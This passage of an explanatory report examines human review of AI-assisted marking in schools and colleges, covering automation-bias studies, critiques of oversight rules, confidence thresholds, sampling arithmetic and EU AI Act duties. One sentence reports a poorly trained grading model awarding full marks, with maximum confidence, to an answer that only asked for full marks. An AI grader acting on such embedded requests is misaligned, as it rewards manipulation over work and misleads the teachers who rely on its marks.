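A reviewer who changes marks freely will also change some that were right. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Participants judged 20 examples without AI and 20 more in each of several conditions with it. The researchers arranged for GPT-4's verdicts to be right in 80% of cases.

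| | Tutors alone | Tutors with AI verdict | Others alone | Others with AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes where the AI was right | 25% | 21% | 22% | 13% |
| Mistakes where the AI was wrong | 52% | 66% | 54% | 76% |
| Correct overall | 70% | 70% | 71% | 74% |

Over 20 examples, the AI's verdict prevented 0.7 mistakes for the average tutor and caused 0.6 new ones, so it made almost no difference overall. The other participants gained more because they followed the AI more often. Neither group matched the 80% accuracy that the AI achieved on its own on this task.

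The study covers one narrow task, and the correct answers were the agreed judgements of two senior tutors and a learning scientist. The tutors were also young, with an average age of 22. But current models are much better than GPT-4, and the more often an AI is right, the more accuracy a reviewer risks losing by overruling it.

Some simple arithmetic shows when review helps. Let e be the share of the AI's marks that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right marks that she makes wrong. Review reduces the number of wrong marks only if:

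e × c > (1 − e) × f

In the video study, experts rejected 44% of wrong scores and 10% of right ones. If a reviewer corrected wrong marks and spoiled right ones at those rates, review would help only if the AI got more than about 19% of its marks wrong. It would improve the results of a system that is wrong a quarter of the time but worsen those of a system that is wrong a tenth of the time. This calculation counts a one-point error the same as a ten-point error, so a reviewer who changed only marks that were badly wrong could do more good than it suggests.

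Adding a person doesn't always help, and a study of radiologists suggests why. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, whereas contextual information unavailable to the AI did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The paper concludes that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to a person or to the AI than to a person with AI help.

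A tutor who reviews a risk flag often has information that the system lacks, while a marker who reads the same anonymous essay as the AI usually has much less extra information. Human review may therefore improve accuracy more in learner tracking than in marking, even though regulators insist on it most firmly in marking.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules like Article 14 can make things worse. He examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, which is closer to human review than to oversight in the wider sense.

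Some human oversight policies restrict solely automated decisions, others stress that people must keep discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input. Green finds no good evidence for any of these approaches. People follow wrong advice from algorithms and override correct advice, and explanations can make them trust a mistaken output more. In several US jurisdictions, judges often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

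If reviewers can't reliably correct an algorithm, requiring human review gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a system it would otherwise have to reject, on the assumption that a person will catch its errors. Green gives the example of Austria's public employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but, when criticised, called it only a second opinion for staff to review.

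Blame then moves to the reviewer. Suppose a university buys a marking tool and gives lecturers two minutes to review each essay's mark. When a student complains, the university replies that a lecturer approved the mark, even though the lecturer chose neither the tool nor the time limit.

The evidence supports Green's claim that human review is unreliable, but it does not show that review is useless. Much of his evidence comes from courts, policing and welfare, and predates today's language models. He also cites an exception, in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors. The Greek teachers corrected much of what was wrong, too.

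Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency that chooses an algorithm. Under his proposal, the agency must first justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, with evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public must then be able to review the justification, and the agency may use the algorithm only after approval.

### Three replies to Green

One response to Green's criticism is to test the reviewers. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a lecturer has an override button and has attended training, while an experiment can show how many wrong marks she finds. Green asks for much the same evidence, so testing is more a concession to his criticism than a rebuttal. Good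 test results also have limits, because lecturers who do well in a quiet week may do worse when they are busy.

Another response is to improve the conditions in which people review. A simple measure is to warn reviewers that the AI can be wrong, which also serves Article 14's requirement on automation bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified fictitious medical samples with help from a biased AI. In the first, with 175 university students, those who learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad advice less often than those who learned that it was right 80% of the time.

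In the third experiment, people who had both a warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without AI. A warning therefore helps but doesn't cancel the effect of seeing a wrong answer. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people kept making a biased AI's errors after they stopped using it. If markers do the same, an exam board can't assume that an examiner who has spent months with an AI tool is an independent check on it.

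The last reply appeals to accountability and doesn't depend on whether review makes marks more accurate. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that documented inspections can turn into "oversight theatre" that satisfies a regulator and changes nothing. But it argues that the principal, the party on whose behalf the AI acts, stays morally answerable whether or not anyone carried out the formal review. On this view, a university can't pass its responsibility to a lecturer by having her click "approve".

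That answers Green's point about blame as a matter of ethics, but the lecturer will still take the blame if a complaints procedure considers only who approved the mark. Green also argues that oversight rules would weaken the accountability of leaders and suppliers even if reviewers caught errors reliably. Accountability is therefore a stronger reason to have a named manager who answers for the system and the marking workload, and a person who can explain and change a disputed mark, than to require quick approval of every mark.

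### Remedies and the evidence for them

Schools and exam boards can change how human review works without changing the AI. The main options address different problems and take different amounts of markers' time.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Effect on the marker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the AI's mark | The AI's mark pulls her towards it | No time saved on marking |
| Plant known errors | Nobody knows what she misses | Slightly more |
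| Give her fewer cases | She can't read the work properly | More for each case |
| Show reasons or evidence | She can't tell what the mark rests on | More reading |
| Record overrides | Nobody knows what she changes | Almost none |

The video study gives some support for having reviewers judge the work before they see the AI's mark. The experts recorded their own ratings before they saw the planted errors, and they revised only 21% of those 312 ratings. About 11 of the revisions (17%) moved towards the false score. An expert who has given her own rating is right to leave it alone when the AI is wrong, though Dong and colleagues take the low revision rate as a sign that people often notice a problem without acting on it. If the AI's mark had been the default, the same inaction would have let the error stand.

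People who judge before seeing the AI's advice also ignore good advice. When the AI was right, the experts revised just 17% of their ratings. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores, but the AI's commentary had influenced the reference scores. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when the researchers used the experts' unaided ratings as the reference, and some of it may have come from rating the same videos twice.

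Since a person still has to mark everything, AI must save time on other work, such as writing feedback. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) reports a semester-long trial in which teaching assistants received an AI draft of written feedback only after they had finished grading. The trial examined whether they gave more feedback and did not test the accuracy of their grades. Still, this order is sensible for a university to copy, because the AI helps with the comments but can't influence the mark.

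Planting known errors measures a reviewer's performance directly. An exam board could put a few deliberately wrong AI marks into each examiner's pile and count how many she corrects, along with how many right marks she changes. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, or the counts will be misleading. The board also has to remove the planted errors before it issues exam results. Dong and colleagues used planted errors to measure detection, so their study doesn't show whether regular planting would keep reviewers more alert.

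A school can limit reviewers' caseloads by hiring more reviewers or sending them fewer scripts. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes a course in which the AI marked routine answers and passed uncertain ones to the instructor. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends accepting the AI's full-credit marks and reserving human grading mainly for partly correct or ambiguous answers. Under that rule, nobody would notice a wrong answer that received full marks, and the student would be unlikely to complain. The rule would also break England's ban on AI as a sole marker in regulated qualifications.

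Sending only uncertain cases to people works if the system is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. Plasencia-Calaña (2025), in *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring*, notes that large language models typically provide no clear or calibrated measure of confidence, unlike many older scoring systems. The study tested GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may do better, but a school should check how well a model's uncertainty flags predict errors before relying on them.

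When the AI passes its low-confidence cases to a person, its suggestions on those cases are also the most likely to mislead. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 test items on which the AI had low confidence, and the AI was wrong on 76. One group saw the AI's suggestions and adopted the wrong ones 61% of the time. A school that passes doubtful scripts to a teacher should therefore hide the AI's mark until she has given her own.

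Giving reasons with the score has mixed results, and a fluent reason can make a bad mark more convincing. In the praise study, written reasons made tutors less likely to reject a correct verdict but raised their error rate on wrong verdicts from 66% to 75%. Chen and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, and tutors took about 10 seconds per example instead of 6.

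Reviewers may do better if the AI shows them evidence without its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this with people checking factual claims, who saw the AI's evidence but not its judgement. The evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's judgement was right, and did not significantly change it when the AI was wrong. A marking tool could highlight the passages that bear on each criterion and let the teacher decide the mark. That design would need its own trial, because a tool that overlooks the best paragraph in an essay could still mislead the teacher.

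### Why an override rate proves little

Recording how often people change the AI's marks is the remedy that takes the least effort, but it is also the easiest to misread. Green notes that some guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is in effect automated. This gives institutions a reason to want some disagreement on record, whether or not it improves anything. The table shows four hypothetical reviewers of the same 200 AI marks, 20 of which are wrong.

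| What the reviewer does | Override rate | Wrong marks corrected | Right marks made wrong | Wrong marks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Changes exactly the wrong marks | 10% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes 20 marks at random | 10% | 2 | 18 | 36 |
| Changes marks freely | 30% | 15 | 45 | 50 |

The second and third reviewers have the same override rate, but one removes every error while the other nearly doubles the number of errors. The fourth looks the most independent but does the most damage. An override rate near zero is just as inconclusive, because careful reviewers also agree with an accurate system.

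Override records become useful when the institution combines them with blind re-marking, which can also show whether lecturers simply defer to a system. The re-marked sample should include scripts whose marks the reviewer changed, to show whether her changes were improvements, and scripts she left alone, to show what she missed. The institution should also record whether each change raised or lowered the mark. If a reviewer lowers generous marks but rarely raises harsh ones, her override rate may seem acceptable while students whom the AI undermarked keep the wrong grade.

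## Finding the points where a person must decide

Blind re-marking shows how well reviewers work, but a school first has to decide where to put them. An oversight point is a step in a workflow where a named person must review, decide or be able to intervene. A school that adds one at every step will probably give its staff more cases than they can read properly. If it adds them only where the software has an approval button, it lets the provider choose where oversight happens.

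### Mapping the workflow

The first task is to list every step where AI output enters the work. The list should include chatbots that teachers use on their own initiative, which a list of purchased software would miss. It should also include settings that determine what people see, such as the threshold for a risk flag.

The next step is to trace each output to its last effect on a person or a publication. A weekly quiz mark appears on a pupil's screen, but it may also feed an average in a report that the head of year uses to choose sets. In that case, the last effect is a place in the lower set. Whoever draws the map should ask staff what they do with each output, since the provider's documents describe only the intended use.

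Which grading errors matter depends on the decision the scores are used for. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026), an AI system graded 520 exam submissions, most of them from India's Physics Olympiad. It matched the official score on 70% of 7,058 question parts and was off by more than a point on 7%. In the final selection camp, its scores would have put the same five students on the national team. In an earlier-stage exam, however, only seven of its top ten were in the official top ten. The same system could therefore be accurate enough for one decision but not another, and examiners would need to check candidates near a cut-off most closely.

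With the map drawn, ask five questions about each output:

1. How serious is the effect if the output is wrong?
2. Can someone undo it, and how soon?
3. How far does the output shape the decision?
4. Would anyone notice the error?
5. Does a rule require a person?

An error is more serious the more people it affects and the more it harms each of them. Whether someone can undo it often depends on when it is corrected, since a corrected grade is of little use once the course the student wanted to take is full. The AI's proposed mark influences the teacher's decision more if she sees it before forming her own view.

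The fourth question is the easiest to answer too optimistically. Students rarely complain about generous marks, and nobody appeals against a missing risk flag. Even harsh marks may go unchallenged. In 2024, only 96 of 7,672 candidates appealed their scores on Estonia's national school-leaving essay, which people mark, and 60% of those appeals raised the score (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*). The candidates who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest, but they are unlikely to have been the only ones with a wrong score.

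Answering the fifth question first makes sense because a rule such as England's ban on AI as a sole marker sets a minimum level of oversight, however little harm an error would do. The other answers then help to decide how much more oversight a step needs.

| Answers | Oversight |
|---|---|
| A rule requires a person, or the effect is serious and hard to undo | A person approves each case before it takes effect |
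| One error does little harm, but many could build up unnoticed | A person checks a sample |
| The learner would notice and can easily get it corrected | The learner can query or appeal |

When a step falls between two rows, the lighter arrangement is usually enough if the AI's output has little effect on the decision and no rule forbids that arrangement. The finished map should name a person for each oversight point and state how much time that person has and what they can change.

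### Standards and published methods

International and European standards on human oversight are both still in preparation. ISO and IEC, which write international standards, are working on ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The draft gives guidance on how people control and monitor AI systems, and it applies to all types of organisation and throughout a system's life. A 12-week ballot on it began in November 2025, and no later version appears to have come out.

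The European draft, prEN 18229-3, is more closely tied to the AI Act. It came out in August 2026, and the public enquiry in Germany closed on 7 October. Germany's standards body, DIN, published its edition as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the contents list has sections on identifying risk scenarios, how quickly a person must react, overload, and testing for automation bias. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring.

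Much of this fits the procedure above. Risk scenarios correspond to the question about seriousness, checking a sample of issued marks is a retrospective review, and sending doubtful marks to a teacher is an intervention triggered by an alert. Approving every grade before it counts doesn't obviously belong under any of the three headings. The draft's section on stopping unreviewed outputs covers only biometric identification.

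The draft is also aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and DIN describes it as not specific to any sector. A provider can use it to design an override function, but a college still has to find out where the marks go. Spain's AI supervisory agency offers practical recommendations for use until the European standards are final. For human oversight, that guideline, AESIA (2025), refers readers to Part 1 of the European framework. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that by May 2026 Part 1 had become a draft on logging alone, so a contract that relies on Part 1 for oversight now cites the wrong document.

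General guides cover what to do at an oversight point. *Define Human Oversight Points*, from New Zealand's AI Forum, advises organisations to set up escalation paths and override procedures, train the staff involved, and check that the arrangements still work. Methods written for education are harder to find. For marking, the closest is Williamson's principle that the evidence a board needs should increase with the stakes and with the AI's influence on the final outcome. This covers the first and third questions. The principle is about evidence that marks are valid, but the same reasoning works for deciding where to put reviewers.

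A map can also save work later. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, schools and universities will typically have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they deploy it, because they are public bodies or provide public services. Much of that assessment concerns who could be harmed and how, which the map already records.

### When a review is worth its cost

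For steps where no rule settles the matter, simple arithmetic can help. Reviewing an output is worthwhile if:

p × d × C > r

A review is worth its cost when p × d × C > r, where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, C is the cost of the error and r is the cost of the review. Suppose that 5% of an AI system's marks are wrong, a reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong ones, an error costs €200 and a review costs €4. The expected benefit of a review is 0.05 × 0.6 × €200 = €6, which is more than it costs. If fewer than 3.3% of the marks were wrong, the review would cost more than its expected benefit.

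The result is sensitive to d, which schools rarely know. If the reviewer corrected 44% of wrong marks, the rate at which experts rejected planted errors in the teaching-video study, the benefit would be €4.40 and barely cover the cost of the review. The rule also ignores correct marks that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. If she did this to 2% of correct marks, at the same €200 each, the average loss would be 0.95 × 0.02 × 200 = €3.80 per review, and the review would do more harm than good once its cost is included.

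C is the hardest number to estimate, and an institution has reason to set it too low because it pays for the review, while the student bears most of the harm from a wrong mark. If the college counts only the €50 it spends on handling a complaint, the benefit falls to €1.50 and review looks wasteful. C should include what the student loses, but any price for a lost university place is partly a guess, so the rule is better for comparing steps with each other than for showing that a serious decision needs no human review.

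The same arithmetic explains selective review, in which people check only the doubtful cases. Suppose the system in the example gives 1,000 marks, of which 50 are wrong, and flags 200 of them as doubtful. Of the doubtful marks, 17% are wrong, compared with 2% of the others. Reviewing a doubtful mark is worth €20.40 on average, but reviewing one of the others is worth only €2.40, which is less than the €4 a review costs.

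| Who reviews what | Cost | Wrong marks corrected | Wrong marks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews anything | €0 | 0 | 50 |
| A person reviews the 200 doubtful marks | €800 | 20 | 30 |
| A person reviews all 1,000 marks | €4,000 | 30 | 20 |

Selective review makes two thirds of the corrections for a fifth of the cost. But 16 of the 30 remaining errors are in work that nobody opened, so selective review doesn't satisfy a rule that requires a person to judge every mark.

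Exam boards used selective review long before language models. Two people mark each Estonian essay independently, and a third reads it if their scores differ by more than 30%, which happened to 8.5% of essays in 2024. When a single AI system does the first marking, there is no second score to compare, so the school needs another way to identify doubtful marks.

### Do confidence scores find the errors?

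The system's own confidence score is the usual sign of when a person must decide. Williamson warns that these scores may not reflect accuracy, and results from 2026 are mixed.

*CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026), from Stockholm University, tested a grading system on 180 short answers from a master's course in data mining. The system sends an answer to the teacher if its confidence is below a threshold. A large error is a mark at least two points away from the teacher's.

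| Threshold | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors among them | Exact agreement on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 | 8 of 12 | 79% |
| 0.50 | 29 | 9 of 12 | 82% |
| 0.60 | 53 | 11 of 12 | 87% |

At the middle threshold, the teacher reads 16% of the answers and sees three quarters of the large errors. But training the system and setting its confidence scores took another 796 answers from the same exam, all marked by a teacher. Counting those answers, a teacher would have read about 85% of the exam. In a course with thousands of answers, the teacher could read a much smaller share if 800 marked answers were still enough.

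The Stockholm team adjusted the scores with answers from the current exam because the system was overconfident when they used answers from earlier years of the same course. In another test, a version with too little training on the course gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that was only a request for full marks.

How well stated confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones also depends on the model. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) used 2,100 decisions about whether students' maths explanations met a criterion. Three small models each stated how confident they were. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong decision, the right one had the higher confidence 86%, 76% and 68% of the time for the three models, compared with 50% by chance. The weakest model used only three different confidence values across all its decisions.

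Other researchers found models' stated confidence even less useful. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three leading models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They left the models' stated confidence out of the analysis because it was uninformative. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested seven openly available models on science answers, and 86% of the confidence scores were above 0.8. Even in the best runs, a school could have automated only about 11% to 20% of the marks if it wanted to keep errors among them to 5%. Newer models may do better, but a school would have to test that.

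Systems that use more than the model's own confidence seem more promising. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) combined the model's confidence with a measure of how consistently people had marked similar answers. Accuracy was 70% on all the answers and about 90% on the rest after they set aside the least certain 40%. A teacher would still have to mark that 40%, plus some answers at the start so that the system could measure consistency.

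A school can also run the same answer through the system several times and see whether the mark changes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this five times per answer with 14 models in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*. Simple measures of how much the marks varied usually predicted errors best, but the ranking of the measures changed more from question to question than from model to model. Repeated marking can't reveal a mistake that the system makes every time. In Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' tests, all five runs agreed about 90% of the time, far more often than the marks were right.

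Asking a different model for a second opinion has a similar weakness. In Corsi and colleagues' study, three models tended to make the same errors, and combining their marks did not reliably beat the best single model.

A provider may guarantee a limit on the error rate among automated verdicts. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes how to use cases that people have already judged to set the threshold so that the error rate very probably stays below a chosen limit. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) also sets its threshold from a test sample, but without such a guarantee. Even a guaranteed limit applies only while new answers resemble those used to set the threshold, and the Stockholm result shows that last year's exam may not be similar enough.

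Even with good confidence scores, human reviewers get the hardest scripts. Burleigh's models were less confident where three expert markers had disagreed, and *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found that models marking French essays also tended to go wrong where human raters disagreed. The reviewer is therefore likely to correct a smaller share of errors among doubtful marks than elsewhere. If d fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the benefit of reviewing a doubtful mark in the earlier example would fall from €20.40 to €10.20. The review would still be worthwhile, but a school might do better to give these scripts to its most experienced marker.

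### What a random sample can show

Selective review says nothing about the marks that the system is sure of, so someone should also check some of those at random. If a share p of marks are wrong and a person checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 2%, each script has a 98% chance of being right. The chance that 100 scripts are all right is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one error is about 87%. For five scripts, the chance of at least one error is about 10%.

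| Scripts checked | Chance of finding an error if 2% are wrong | Error rate that a clean sample can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 45% |
| 30 | 45% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 3% |
| 150 | 95% | 2% |

A head of department is more likely to ask what it means when a check finds no errors. For this, the last column gives the error rate at which a sample would still contain no errors one time in 20. A teacher who checks five scripts and finds no errors has learned very little, since nearly half of all the marks could be wrong.

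These figures assume that the checker recognises every error. If she recognises 60% of them, the chance of finding at least one error in 100 scripts falls from 87% to 70%. Checking a sample also leaves most errors uncorrected, as in the journal example. People check a sample to decide whether to trust, fix or stop the system.

In a class of 30, a sample small enough to save time can't show much about how well the AI marks, so the teacher should read all the work if the marks matter. If they don't, she can pool her checks with those of colleagues who use the same system for the same task, or combine her own over a term.

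A random sample can easily miss errors that are concentrated in a small group. Suppose 1,000 students take a test and 40 of them are still learning the language. The system gets 10% of their marks wrong but under 2% of everyone else's, so the overall error rate is 2%. A random sample of 100 will include about four of these students, and there is only a 34% chance that it includes even one of their wrong marks. A single wrong mark would look like bad luck. Checking all 40 scripts takes less time than checking the sample of 100 and would very probably reveal the problem. The school should therefore sample separately from each group it has reason to worry about, and check every script if the group is small.

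### The procedure applied to a writing course

Suppose a college buys an online writing course for 600 students aged 16 to 18. Its AI drafts a question for each of ten weekly tasks, marks the answers and comments on them, flags students who seem to be struggling, and proposes a final grade based on two essays. Students need a certain grade to enter the advanced course. The college treats the weekly tasks as practice.

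When staff draw the map, they find that the weekly marks are also used to set the risk flags. If a student's marks are too generous, she may therefore never appear on the tutor's list, even though those marks don't count toward her grade.

| AI output | Last effect of an error | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Question for a weekly task | All 600 students answer a faulty question | An editor approves each question |
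| Mark for a weekly task | Wasted practice, or a wrong or missing flag | A teacher checks random samples |
| Comment on a weekly task | A student follows bad advice for a week | The student can query it |
| Risk flag | An unnecessary call, or no help | A tutor looks into each flag and samples unflagged students |
| Proposed final grade | A student loses a place on the advanced course | A teacher decides each grade |

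Approving the questions is cheap because there are only ten. Even if a faulty question wastes only €2 worth of each student's time, the total loss across 600 students is €1,200. If each question has a 5% chance of a fault and an editor corrects 60% of faults, reviewing a question saves €36 on average and might cost €10.

There are 6,000 weekly marks, and if a wrong one costs €5, reviewing a mark brings an average benefit of 15 cents. Approving every mark would waste time that teachers could spend on the final essays. But appeals alone are not enough, because teachers can't rely on students to report marks that are too generous. A teacher could check 150 random marks in the first fortnight, when nobody yet knows how well the system works here, and 100 a month after that. She should also check all the early marks of any small group that the system may treat differently, such as students writing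 in their second language.

The comments need only the lightest oversight, a button that sends a questionable comment to the teacher. A student can compare the advice with her own text, ignore it if it seems wrong and ask about it in class. This is enough only because the comments don't affect the mark, the flag or the grade. Students should be able to query the other outputs too, but those also need stronger oversight.

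A tutor needs to look into each flag before anyone treats the student as at risk. The tutor also phones 20 randomly chosen unflagged students. If 5% of all unflagged students are struggling, she has a 64% chance of reaching at least one of them. That sample is too small to find every student the system misses, so she also asks teachers for names.

A person must decide the final grade in every case, because the effect is serious, a course that has filled up may be impossible to join later, and the law or the college's own rules may well require it. Each teacher marks the essays before seeing the system's proposed grade. If the two grades differ, a second teacher reads the essays without seeing either grade. The system therefore saves little marking time. If the college doesn't have enough staff time for this, it could set one final essay instead of two, which would halve the marking without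 leaving any grade to the system.

### What should trigger a new look

A map shows the workflow as it was when someone drew it. ISO/IEC 42005 includes guidance on when to assess the impact of an AI system and at what stages of the system's life. For the writing course, an annual review of the map would miss most of the changes that matter, so the college should review it whenever such a change happens.

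After adopting a new model, prompt or mark scheme, the college should go back to checking 150 marks in a fortnight and reset any confidence threshold. These changes can affect how closely the system's marks match official scores. Pathak and colleagues raised exact agreement from 63% to 70% by revising the grading instructions and having the system work page by page, but another revision could lower it.

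When the students change, a person must decide again whether to rely on the AI. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the highest kappa was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, and no model or prompt was best at all three. A college that opens a second campus or starts teaching adults can't assume that its old test results still apply.

The college's own checks should also be able to trigger a review. Suppose it has accepted an error rate of 2% for weekly marks. At that rate, a sample of 100 marks would contain six or more errors less than 2% of the time, so finding six is a good reason to stop the marking and investigate. A sudden rise in queries is also worth checking. So is a cut in the time teachers have for each essay, because they may catch fewer errors even if the system hasn't changed.

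The easiest change to miss is a new use for an existing output, such as when a school starts counting practice quizzes toward a grade. If the college decides in January to count the weekly marks for 20% of the final grade, each mark can affect who gets a place on the advanced course, so a teacher has to approve each one. At five minutes each, approving a year's 6,000 marks would take 500 hours, which the college should know before it announces the change.

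## What to tell buyers and regulators

A buyer learns almost nothing from the phrase "human in the loop", because a provider can truthfully use it whether a teacher spends 500 hours approving 6,000 weekly marks or an administrator approves all 6,000 with one click. Texas parents learn much more from the state's published figure that people scored 28% of the open-ended answers in spring 2024 than from officials' statement that human judgement is at the centre of their scoring.

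A useful statement covers seven things for each oversight point. The table shows what a buyer could miss if the provider leaves one out.

| What to state | What could otherwise stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Which step a person reviews | She checks the questions, and nobody checks the marks |
| Who reviews | A technician at the provider who doesn't know the subject |
| What the reviewer sees | The AI's mark without the essay |
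| How many cases, and in how much time | 200 essays in an afternoon |
| What the reviewer may change | The comments, but not the mark |
| How often she changes something | Nobody knows, because nobody records it |
| What happens on appeal | The same system marks the work again |

Most of this takes only a sentence or two. A provider could write that a teacher of the subject reads every final essay, has about 15 minutes for each, and enters her own grade before the system shows its proposal. The figure for changed grades means little by itself, so the statement should also give the results of blind re-marking.

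A provider can't supply all seven answers before a sale. It knows what its screen shows a teacher, but only the college knows how many essays that teacher must mark each week. European law divides the paperwork between provider and deployer in a similar way.

### Who writes and who sees each document

Most of the AI Act's duties here apply only to high-risk systems, and only from December 2027.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can see it |
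|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Provider | The deployer, and the public through an EU database |
| Notice that AI is in use | Deployer | The learner |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services | A national authority; the public sees a summary if a public authority wrote it |
| Assessment behind an exemption | Provider | National authorities that ask for it; the public sees only which exemption the provider claims |
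| Explanation of a decision | Deployer | The learner who asks for it |

The instructions for use come first, because the college's later documents depend on them. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires them to include the system's purpose, its tested level of accuracy, known circumstances that could change that accuracy, and the human oversight measures. Providers must give results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". A college with many students who write in their second language should ask for those results anyway.

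Article 13 doesn't require the provider to report how well reviewers caught errors. The provider can simply write in its instructions that a qualified teacher must read each essay in full before approving its mark. Article 26 then requires the college, as the deployer, to take measures to ensure that it follows those instructions. If the college allows only two minutes per essay, the college has probably broken the rules, which is the shift of blame that Green warned about.

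Before signing, a buyer can protect itself by asking how long review took in the provider's own trials and what share of wrong marks the reviewers corrected. If the provider never tested this, it has no evidence that reviewers can follow the instruction to read every essay, or that they will correct wrong marks when they do.

### What the college owes once it starts

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended Article 26. A college must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It can organise its own staff and resources as it chooses, so the law sets no caseload or minimum time. To show it met this duty, a college needs a record of the reviewers, their training and the time they were given.

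The college must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could put people's rights at risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The provider can then learn about faults that only teachers see.

The system's automatic logs can help settle a dispute about a grade. A deployer that controls these logs must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A student who receives a mark in October may not learn until June that it kept her off the advanced course. By then, a college that kept the logs for only six months could have deleted them. It would be safer to keep them until the last appeal deadline has passed, if data protection law allows it.

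A college that deploys a high-risk AI system to make, or help make, decisions about learners must tell them that they are subject to its use. One line in a course handbook might meet the literal requirement, even if it doesn't say who reviews the grades or how to challenge one. Two more sentences could cover both points. If the college also uses the system on staff, for example to monitor how they grade, it must tell them and their representatives before it starts.

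### The impact assessment

Before a college first uses a high-risk system, it may have to assess how that use could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 imposes this duty on public bodies and on private ones that provide public services, and *Recital 96* gives education as an example of such services. A private exam board whose certificates universities rely on is therefore probably covered, though a company that sells a hobby writing course may not be.

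The assessment must describe the process in which the college will use the system, how long and how often it will be used, who it could affect, and how it could harm them. It must also cover how the college will carry out human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The college sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard template, which the EU's AI Office is still preparing.

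Under the July 2026 amendments, a college can refer to its data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, instead of writing the same thing twice. In similar cases, it can also rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider. But a provider's general assessment can't describe the college's teachers or their workload, so a college that copies it unchanged would have no description of its own human oversight.

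*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, offers a five-phase method and a questionnaire, written mainly for public authorities. Colleges will probably need such help. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 38 providers, deployers and experts for its *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). None of the providers and deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way, and none of the respondents in education mentioned the right to education. The interviews took place when the Act was new, so practice may have improved.

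FRA also noticed that people relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks, and warns that it "cannot be the sole" solution. If an assessment lists biased marks as a risk, having a teacher review all marks is therefore not enough to deal with it. The college would also need to know whether marks differ between groups and whether its teachers notice the differences.

Article 27 requires the deployer to update its assessment when one of these elements changes. For example, if a college starts counting practice marks towards the final grade, it has changed the process it described, and the authority's copy of the assessment is out of date.

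### A public database

Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database before they sell them. Deployers that are public authorities must also register their use, under the European Commission's *Article 49*. If such a deployer finds that the provider has not registered a high-risk system, the deployer must not use that system.

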